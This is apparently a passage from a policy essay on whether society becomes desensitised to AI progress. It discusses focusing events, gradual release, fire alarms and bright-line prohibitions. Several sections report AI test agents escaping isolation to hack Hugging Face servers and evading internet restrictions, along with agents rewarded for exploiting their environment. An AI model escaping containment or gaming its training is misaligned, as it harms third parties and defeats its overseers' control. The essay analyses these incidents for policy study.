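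Reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that perplexity measures, teaches a model by trial and reward to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A company that had reached the perplexity floor could leave its perplexity there and keep making the model more capable through reinforcement learning. Permitted models would then keep getting more powerful, even though nobody had relaxed the limit or become used to a looser one. Kaplan would therefore combine loss with other measurements, as Pachocki's proposal also allows. Each added measurement closes a loophole, but it also gives companies another number to negotiate when they near a limit.

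## Do sudden incidents undo normalization?

If people get used to AI because it changes in small steps, a large, frightening event might make them alert again. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. A possible example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

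### What follows a shock

Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, defined focusing events as sudden, rare events that do harm or reveal the risk of greater harm, and that the public learns about at almost the same time as officials. The last condition matters because it leaves nobody time to manage the news. Birkland expected such an event to put a problem on the agenda, but to change policy mainly where organized groups were ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake safety after each earthquake, while hurricanes had few such advocates and led mostly to disaster relief. Many groups also pressed for action on oil spills. Congress had argued about liability for spills for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

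Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. His 1972 essay on environmentalism described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry. Then some event alarms the public, which assumes that the problem can be solved quickly. As people gradually realize what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they lose interest, and the issue then gets only occasional attention. On this account, alarm about AI would fade whether or not AI became any safer. But Downs also thought that agencies and programs founded during the alarm tend to survive it, so it matters a great deal which ones are set up before the public loses interest.

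Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that policy hardly changes for long periods and then changes a lot at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Usually a small circle of officials and companies controls an issue, and most shocks don't change policy much. Occasionally the public comes to see the issue differently and opponents find a sympathetic court, committee or state government, and these two changes reinforce each other. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, we should expect most incidents to have little effect and a few to lead to major changes, and we can't predict which from an incident's size. In the United States, for example, orders for new nuclear reactors had already stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island.

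### Eight weeks of warning

OpenAI could have acted early enough to prevent the Hugging Face incident. In late May, an internal team saw that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In its August technical report, OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

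According to Fortune's (2026) timeline, the core of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on July 21 it said so publicly. Constantin reports that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

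The June decision may be an example of normalization of deviance, but only if the on-call staff knew that a similar anomaly had appeared in May and were reassured because nothing terrible had followed. They may simply have misjudged an unfamiliar alert.

In remarks that AI safety researchers circulated that summer, Sam Altman called this the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and was a little surprised that more people didn't feel the same. The muted reaction has ordinary explanations. An oil spill produces pictures of dead birds, whereas the damage at Hugging Face was to servers and private code at a company most people had never heard of. Altman also knew what OpenAI was about to release. People who had never followed AI closely enough to have a baseline could be indifferent to the news without any baseline having shifted.

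In mid-September, Altman told Fortune in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that he thought "a lot more people" were now grappling with the issues. When the interviewer mentioned a wild week of news, he replied, "They're all wild now." That reply suggests normalization more directly than the quote in the interview's headline, "You get used to anything", which is about the burden of running OpenAI.

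### Two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had ended a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped some other work immediately after the incident, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

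OpenAI had a reason to stop apart from the shock of the attack. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On August 7 it had determined that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written in advance, committed it to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further protections, whether or not anyone was frightened. The framework did not prohibit such models outright, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the determination. Fortune (2026) noted that it was the first model the company had rated a critical cybersecurity risk.

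Some skeptics suspected that the pause cost OpenAI little. According to OpenAI's technical report, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and that would give any company a commercial reason to stop and fix the training. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The pause could have been both costly and good for business. It would still count as a pause, but it would be weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping were purely a sacrifice.

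Anthropic's position changed within weeks. In August it was saying it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By September 2 it had revealed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause is the better evidence that the shock had changed something, because a company that was getting used to escapes would have reacted less strongly to later ones. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models and didn't resume until October 1. In June, the test had continued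 even though agents were active where they shouldn't have been. The September breach had much milder consequences, but it halted nearly everything for eleven days.

(OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. News of the pause came within hours of its disclosure that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites.)

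### Washington changes its tone

Two days after OpenAI's July disclosure, members of the House unveiled a "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bipartisan bill would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably had some of it ready, as Birkland would expect.

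Attention was still high in September. Senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate sets of questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should be liable ("if you break it, you pay for it") and said Altman had declined an invitation.

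The same hearing also showed Downs's third stage, in which people start to weigh the drawbacks of acting on a problem. Senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI's opponents had also turned to another venue, the courts, as Baumgartner and Jones would predict. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued in California to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

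Only some of what happened in Washington that autumn was a response to the Hugging Face incident. LaCasse noted in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill, but people close to the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Astra's release and the first of the famous mathematical proofs came in the same few weeks, and nobody can say how much each event contributed.

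President Trump's statements on AI risks shifted repeatedly. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Later that month he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they left the country ahead of China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against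 robust regulations*, 2026).

The task force kept working, although someone going only by his words might conclude that the alarm had passed within ten weeks. In early December it gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, a much stricter demand than the voluntary reviews of June.

### The Security Council

On September 23 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. CeSIA called it the first time the Council had treated loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that Britain's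 foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make the control of AI central to the G20 when Britain chairs it next year. Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The United States answered that worries about control did not justify pausing development or building a new global governance structure. China called for shared governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) noted. The United States had already rejected centralized global governance of AI before the Security Council a year earlier, so the shock changed its position on this point very little.

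When the Council returned to AI on November 24, it mostly discussed war. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes a session about drones, disinformation and AI that helps choose targets, in which Secretary-General Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Autonomous weapons are a serious subject, and the UN has been discussing them for longer than runaway models. But a focusing event can lose its effect this way even while attention stays high, because AI remains on the agenda while the discussion returns to the part of it that diplomats already know.

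### One finding in 185

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads CeSIA, had argued shortly before the incident that AI safety was held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of research. After the incident, Segerie wrote that a warning shot becomes an opportunity for regulation only if someone works to make it one. CeSIA put aside other work to do this, and Segerie thought the field as a whole was doing it "far too slowly".

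Segerie later cited a tally by Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper to support the case for incidents over test results. They traced 1,002 published AI evaluation findings. Of these, 185 concerned a named company, and only one of those led to binding policy action. In that case, Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, and the US government "pulled" the model for three weeks.

Fable 5 returned to the public 19 days after the government's restriction, so "three weeks" is about right. "Pulled" is less precise, since the government had barred only foreign nationals and Anthropic chose to suspend the model fully. The restriction, the only binding action in the tally, was no longer in force by the end of June.

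One in 185 is a very low rate, but it doesn't show that incidents work better, because there is no matching tally of incidents. The Hugging Face breach might also score zero by the same strict standard, unless the auditor deadline turns out to be enforceable. Counting only binding action also leaves out responses such as the urgent meetings of bank chiefs and the voluntary review scheme that Anthropic's findings about Mythos prompted. An evaluation can also succeed without leading to binding action, because, as one critic replied to Segerie, its purpose is to give accurate information, for instance to a company deciding whether to release a model.

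Segerie's main claim is partly true by definition, because a warning only becomes law if somebody turns it into one. The testable version is that a shock has more effect where people already have a specific proposal ready, and Birkland's comparison of earthquakes with hurricanes supports this. But a warning can also matter before anyone makes policy out of it. For example, OpenAI changed how it trains models when Congress had only written letters.

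Segerie also predicted that, by default, export controls would get stronger and OpenAI would lift its pause after mild improvements to its safeguards. OpenAI did lift both pauses on terms it had set itself, although the improvements were more than mild.

### What was left in December

| Response | Began | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | July–August; September 20 | Over |
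| OpenAI's new safeguards | August | In force, but the company can change them |
| House "kill switch" bill | July 23 | Not law |
| White House task force | October 4 | Auditors due by December 31 |
| Security Council debate | September 23 | A second debate, mainly about war; no binding limits |
| Stronger bills in Congress | Late autumn | Three proposals, none passed |

The safeguards are the most tangible result. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star", so for now OpenAI decides how much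 evidence is enough.

The bills got stronger as the incident receded, which Downs's cycle doesn't predict so soon. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One would require a license to release an advanced model, which they think would effectively formalize what the Trump administration already does. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities may grow.

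That clause can be traced to a public letter that prominent safety experts signed after the breach, calling for coordinated "pacing" between countries. OpenAI used the word for its own pause in August, and by December legislators had written the idea into a draft. The clause limits growth rather than banning superintelligence, but according to Hashim and colleagues, no bill in Congress had contained anything like it four months earlier. They call SAFE the first to tackle pacing directly.

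The legislative response may come to nothing. SAFE is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. Congress's attention was also shifting. In the week when two of the three bills appeared, the hearings that made news in both chambers were about Nvidia and whether its chips had reached China.

It's too early to choose between the theories. Congress took 17 months to act after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, on a subject it had debated for years. On the same schedule, it would pass an AI law in December 2027. If the drafts are abandoned and nobody reads the auditors' reports, Downs will have been right. A new regulator with the power to stop a model would be the kind of sudden change that Baumgartner and Jones described, and it would probably outlast the alarm that led to it.

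### Can people get used to incidents?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had also hacked four other services, and that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both acknowledged that their own models had broken into real systems during testing. The incident involving federal websites and the September escape followed. A focusing event has to be rare, and such incidents were no longer very rare.

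Total attention is a poor guide to whether people are getting used to incidents. Let $A_n$ be the attention on AI danger just after incident $n$, with the first incident worth 1. Suppose, for illustration, that incidents come once a month, that attention halves every two months, and that each incident adds 30% less attention than the one before. Then

$$A_n=\frac{A_{n-1}}{\sqrt{2}}+0.7^{\,n-1}$$

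In this example, attention rises to 1.41 after the second incident and 1.48 after the third, then falls to 1.39, 1.23 and 1.03. People are getting used to incidents from the start, but anyone who measured only total attention would see growing alarm for the first two months. The busy autumn in Washington could therefore have happened whether or not sudden incidents undo normalization.

Comparing reactions to similar incidents is more informative. Some observers complained that OpenAI took most of the blame although Anthropic had a comparable problem. That could be normalization, since Anthropic's disclosure came second, but OpenAI's breach may also have been worse, and OpenAI is better known. The September escape is evidence against normalization, because the company responded more strongly to this later, milder incident. However, we'd expect engineers who have just been through a crisis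 to stay alert, while staff who join in 2028 will know about it only from the documentation.

Pauses could also become ordinary. When OpenAI announced the second pause, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, Condon reported. Routine pauses would be healthy in one way, since airlines regularly ground aircraft for inspection and passengers are better off for it. But they would also make each pause less useful as a warning to everyone else. If OpenAI's fifth pause gets little press coverage, it may mean that stopping early has become routine or that stopping no longer involves much. To tell which, one would look at what the company had to prove before it resumed.

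## Does gradual release weaken a society's response or give it time to prepare?

OpenAI has long defended gradual release as the safer way to introduce AI, though it may also get people used to the technology. In 2023, the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing successively more powerful models on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI would learn from each release and so avoid having only "one shot to get it right". The company argued that this would give governments time to regulate and let people work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

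OpenAI was more guarded in 2019, when it at first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The company now calls that "outsized caution" and blames its old belief that AGI would arrive as a sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees. He thinks GPT-2's staged release was already gradual, and that the caution made sense given what anyone knew then. Because GPT-2 looks harmless beside today's models, it is easy to forget that nobody could be sure in 2019 that it was harmless.

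A good reason to release AI early is that its social effects are hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI-driven election manipulation many people had predicted had not materialized. They add that in 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI development very accurately but was mostly wrong about its effects on society. Regulators who relied only on forecasts might have prepared for the wrong problems.

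But a weak model can't reveal every fault of a strong one. No chatbot from 2023 could have broken into Hugging Face, so nobody could learn from releasing one how a model with that ability would behave. OpenAI expected the transition to AGI to be fast in its final stages even if it started slowly, so people might spend years adjusting to a slow pace and then face a faster one. The company promised to rethink continuous release if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

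More recent statements suggest that OpenAI no longer expects small releases alone to produce enough adjustment. Its *Built for broad benefit* says the world should be able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that society can keep pace. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* warns that "incremental policy updates won't be enough".

### Getting used to wonders

In 2023, OpenAI valued slow change because it left time to make rules. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, put more weight on people's ability to adapt. (The "singularity" is the expected point at which technology outgrows human abilities.) He wrote that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very quickly start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. As he put it, "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes." His account is close to the first three steps of the argument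 about shifting baselines, but he presents them as good news.

Altman also observed that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". That is true, but it isn't reassuring. If capability $C$ doubles every $d$ months, then over any period of $s$ months

$$\frac{C(t+s)}{C(t)}=2^{s/d}$$

The right side of the equation doesn't include the date $t$, so with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, each year's models are about ten times as capable as the previous year's. This growth rate is the same whether current capabilities are harmless or dangerous, so a manageable past few years is little evidence about the next few.

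Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubted that people had adapted at all. He thought they mostly ignored new AI abilities because they were busy, and said he hadn't had time to learn everything OpenAI's o3 could do himself. He also objected that nobody can adapt to something that kills them. If he is right that people are ignoring AI, they may still be shocked when it affects them, but they haven't used the time to prepare.

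Altman had a reason to sound calm. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and read his essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Fortune reported that by July 2026 he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

### Smoke under the door

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no unmistakable event would alert people before AGI itself. If he is right, people who aren't alarmed by small steps may not get a clearer warning first.

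Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors feigning apathy responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded. In Yudkowsky's explanation, people glance at one another for a cue while everyone tries to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

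Yudkowsky expected AI progress to give only ambiguous warning signs. After each milestone, someone could say that the task was easier than people had thought, as happened with chess. He didn't expect experts to settle the matter, because even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge how far away it is. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first airplane, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. At a conference where AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI wouldn't manage within two years. After a silence, two people tentatively answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80–90% on the Winograd schemas. Within months, a new method had reached as much as 70% on the schemas, up from 50–60%.

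Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, replied that people rarely need an alarm of this kind, and that even fire alarms don't work that way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks concern usually grows gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else smells smoke, someone else goes to look, and each worried person makes it easier for the next to speak. She gives the example of genetic engineering, where a few scientists' worries about certain experiments led to the Asilomar conference, despite opposition from colleagues until the end. She also cites the ozone hole, where a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible, but the report came about because smaller groups were already worried. Grace's cases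 show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they usually do so in time.

Whether concern spreads can depend on very few people. Suppose that ten people are in a smoky room. The first will leave even if nobody else has, the second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. All ten get out. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first leaves, even though the danger is the same and only one person's willingness to go has changed. Grace and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right if they are describing different groups of people.

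Yudkowsky would see gradual release as producing more ambiguous evidence for people to argue about, whereas Grace would say each release gives worried people something to point to besides their own fear. Her example in 2021 was GPT-3.

Grace has mostly been right that alarm about AI can become respectable. By September 2026, the heads of AI companies were warning the UN Security Council about loss of control, and most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about human survival. Yudkowsky could answer that this happened only once AGI was close or, as some scholars believe, had already arrived. He was right that people would not agree on what to do. Grace had anticipated one reason for this disagreement. When some people leave a building for fear of fire and others stay, the two groups may come to resent each other, and fear becomes a sign of which side someone is on. The widening gap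 between American liberals and conservatives on AI fits this description.

Grace also noted that fire alarms exist only because people build them. Someone who worries about reacting too slowly to a gradual danger can decide in advance what would make them leave, before the decision looks like panic. A fixed threshold for AI is this kind of alarm, and OpenAI's rule about "Critical" cybersecurity models worked as one in August 2026. It matters more that someone has the authority to act when a model crosses the threshold than that the public is startled that day.

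### Is calm simply accurate?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers a reason for calm other than forgetting or pride. They expect AI to change society much as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws change around them. Each stage can only go so fast, so rapid progress in research doesn't bring rapid change in organizations and laws. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

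Early figures suggest that people are slow to take up new AI capabilities. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Someone who is calm because daily life is changing slowly hasn't lowered their standards. But the same figures weaken OpenAI's case for gradual release, because people can't learn much from a model they don't try. OpenAI itself called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense".

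Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so their view is neither confirmed by a weak model nor refuted by a breakthrough. They asked how good people's evidence about where AI is heading could have been if one product update changed their minds.

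They have changed their minds about why AI feels so fast. They first attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias, but now think that slow deployment used to protect people from constant decisions. A family in the 1990s might hear about the internet, try it at work or at a friend's house, and buy a computer years later when prices had fallen. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and each has to decide whether to use it. Capability can therefore rise in small steps without the experience feeling gradual.

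Narayanan and Kapoor's account is weakest on dangers that arise before release. They hold that risks materialize when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption did not protect the victims. They could reply that the isolation around the models failed and that they recommend strong outside limits. They also acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Anthropic now says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so that footnote deserves more attention than it got in 2025.

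In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call for making society more resilient rather than doing nothing, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Narayanan's World Bank presentation of the essay did, however, sum up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't make it false.

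### Three paths to the same capability

Suppose AI reaches a dangerous capability on the same date in three worlds. In the first, companies release every improvement. In the second, a developer works in secret and then reveals the result. In the third, companies release models regularly but keep much stronger ones for themselves.

| Path | What the public learns | When it could object | What depends on AI by then |
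|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent public release | What the newest models can do, and their everyday faults | At every step, though each looks small | The work and habits of many users |
| Secrecy, then a jump | Almost nothing until the end | Only once the capability exists | Very little outside the project |
| Public release far behind internal models | What older models could do | At every public step, but too late for the newest models | Users rely on the older models, and the company's research on the newer ones |

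Keeping intermediate models secret preserves the shock of a large advance. A column in the Oman Observer, *How GPT-5 surprised me*, held that OpenAI had released models so fast that it "cannibalised the shock" people would have felt if nothing had come between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the shock comes late. In the earlier worked example, a single yearly release alarmed people when six small ones didn't, yet that release was already past the fixed line. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that AGI would arrive this way, with little visible outside "a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima". Even Hiroshima didn't make the right response obvious to everyone. Grace points out that Japan hadn't surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. A society surprised by AGI would have few habits to give up, but its regulators would never have examined a capable model.

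A lag between internal and public models is harder to recognize, because the public sees the same small steps as it would with immediate release. If internal models are $L$ months ahead and capability doubles every $d$ months, internal models are $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as public ones. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-month lead makes them about 1.2 times as capable, and a six-month lead about 3.2 times. If faster AI research then cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the same six-month lead would make them about ten times as capable, and the public would know much less about what existed even though the company was no slower to release its models.

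Companies have released some models immediately and delayed others. OpenAI soon released Astra, for example, while Anthropic at first held Mythos back from the public. Delaying a release creates a gap in knowledge, which companies could close by disclosing what their internal models can do. OpenAI suggested something similar in 2023, when it wrote that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

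Frequent release gives the public the most chances to object, but each release also makes objecting harder, because people come to depend on the technology. When GPT-5 came out, users complained even about losing OpenAI's older chatbots. A hospital or bank that had reorganized its work around AI would have much more to lose.

### Preparation and acceptance

Both sides can agree that people get used to AI. They disagree about whether society prepares for it faster than people come to accept it. If each release leads to better tests, more experienced regulators and enforceable rules, a public that is used to AI may still be safer than one that is amazed by it. But if releases mainly add users and investment, society's power to stop a dangerous model may grow more slowly than the disruption that stopping it would cause.

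Accepting AI can mean depending on it as well as approving of it. A hospital's staff can distrust AI and still be unable to manage a week without it, so the steady level of worry in opinion polls doesn't settle whether gradual release weakens a society's response. A more useful yearly record would measure preparation by how quickly a government could halt a widely used model, and dependence by how much damage the halt would do. Nobody seems to publish either figure.

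The rough evidence available isn't encouraging for OpenAI's 2023 argument. Many more Americans use chatbots than two years ago, while Congress has yet to pass a strong AI law. But there has been some preparation outside the law. Companies have learned to contain models better because earlier ones escaped, and outside evaluators have become much more experienced. These gains would help more if the evaluators could stop a release, but at present they can usually only advise against it.

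## Have fixed prohibitions survived step-by-step pressure in other fields?

A ban on superintelligence would have to withstand many requests to allow a system only slightly more capable than the last permitted one. The logic of such requests is very old. In the fourth century BC, according to the usual account, the Greek philosopher Eubulides asked how many grains of wheat make a heap. One grain doesn't, and a single extra grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap:

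$$\neg H(1),\qquad \forall n\,\bigl(\neg H(n)\rightarrow\neg H(n+1)\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall n\,\neg H(n)$$

Here $H(n)$ means that $n$ grains make a heap. This is the sorites problem, named after the Greek word for heap. It can arise with any vague word, because if the word fits one case, it seems to fit every case that is only slightly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) calls this property "tolerance".

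Most philosophers of vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. Some believe that a heap begins at an exact number of grains and that nobody can discover the number. Others hold that any way of making "heap" precise would give an exact number, but that ordinary usage doesn't determine which one. The second view is more encouraging for legislators, because a law can choose a number without discovering it.

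If we replace "isn't a heap" with "is safe enough to allow", the argument seems to permit any AI system. But it also works in reverse. If we start from a system that everyone considers too dangerous and weaken it slightly at each step, we end up banning the pocket calculator. Because the argument supports both conclusions equally well, it gives no reason to move a line, though it may still persuade an official who sees only one request at a time.

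### Slopes and bright lines

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) defined a slippery slope as a case where a decision you like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. This can happen even if there is a good distinction between the two decisions, because others may not draw the line where you would.

Some of the mechanisms are psychological. Voters have little time for politics and save it for large changes, and reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. People may also infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons, as Volokh explains in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*.

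Other mechanisms don't depend on people getting used to anything. In one of Volokh's examples, half of voters own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, and non-owners favor it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses with 47.5% of the vote. The legislature then requires expensive safety training, which discourages new buyers, and over the years the owners' share falls to 40%. The ban now wins with 53% (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 75%), although neither group's views have changed. In another example, Congress legalizes marijuana but not marijuana advertising. The legal sellers grow into a large industry, which then lobbies for the right to advertise. A limit on AI could lose support in the same way if more people's jobs and savings came to depend on AI companies.

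Volokh's examples are mostly hypothetical, so they show how a prohibition could fail but not how often this happens. Volokh also concedes that a series of small changes may provoke more total opposition than one large change.

In the Nobel Prize lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) explained why people at war respect some boundaries that make little military sense. In the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb airbases in China as long as Chinese bombing raids came from North Korea, so Chinese planes from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The touchdown was militarily pointless, but both sides could recognize the border, and neither could be sure where the fighting would stop if they ignored it. On this view, an arbitrary line can hold because it is conspicuous. A slightly different line might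 be just as reasonable, but nothing would lead each side to expect the other to stop there.

### Fourteen days

British law has limited research on human embryos to 14 days since 1990. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, six years after the birth of the first IVF baby. The limit comes earlier if the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's axis, appears before day 14. Warnock admitted that the exact number was arbitrary but wanted a limit that was easy to apply, and "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

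The 14-day rule on human embryo research is 36 years old, but it has been tested only in the last ten. Before 2016, laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only about nine days, so nobody could have broken it. That year, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* explains that scientists now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die anyway.

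Proposals to extend the limit soon followed. In 2021 an international society of stem cell researchers removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's embryo research regulator, the HFEA, recommended the same limit in 2024, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026, after the most extensive review since the law passed, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days, which would let scientists study the closing of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Parliament hasn't changed the law.

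This isn't how the sorites problem would lead us to expect a line to fail. None of these bodies asked for day 15, then day 16. They proposed one jump, to a round number of weeks or to a point where something visible happens in the embryo, as we'd expect if people who give up one conspicuous line look for another. The next line may not be any more permanent. An earlier proposal for 28 days, which BioEdge reported, promised "an inflexible barrier" that would never change, and the Nuffield Council has now suggested 30. (The two proposals came from different people, so nobody has broken a promise.)

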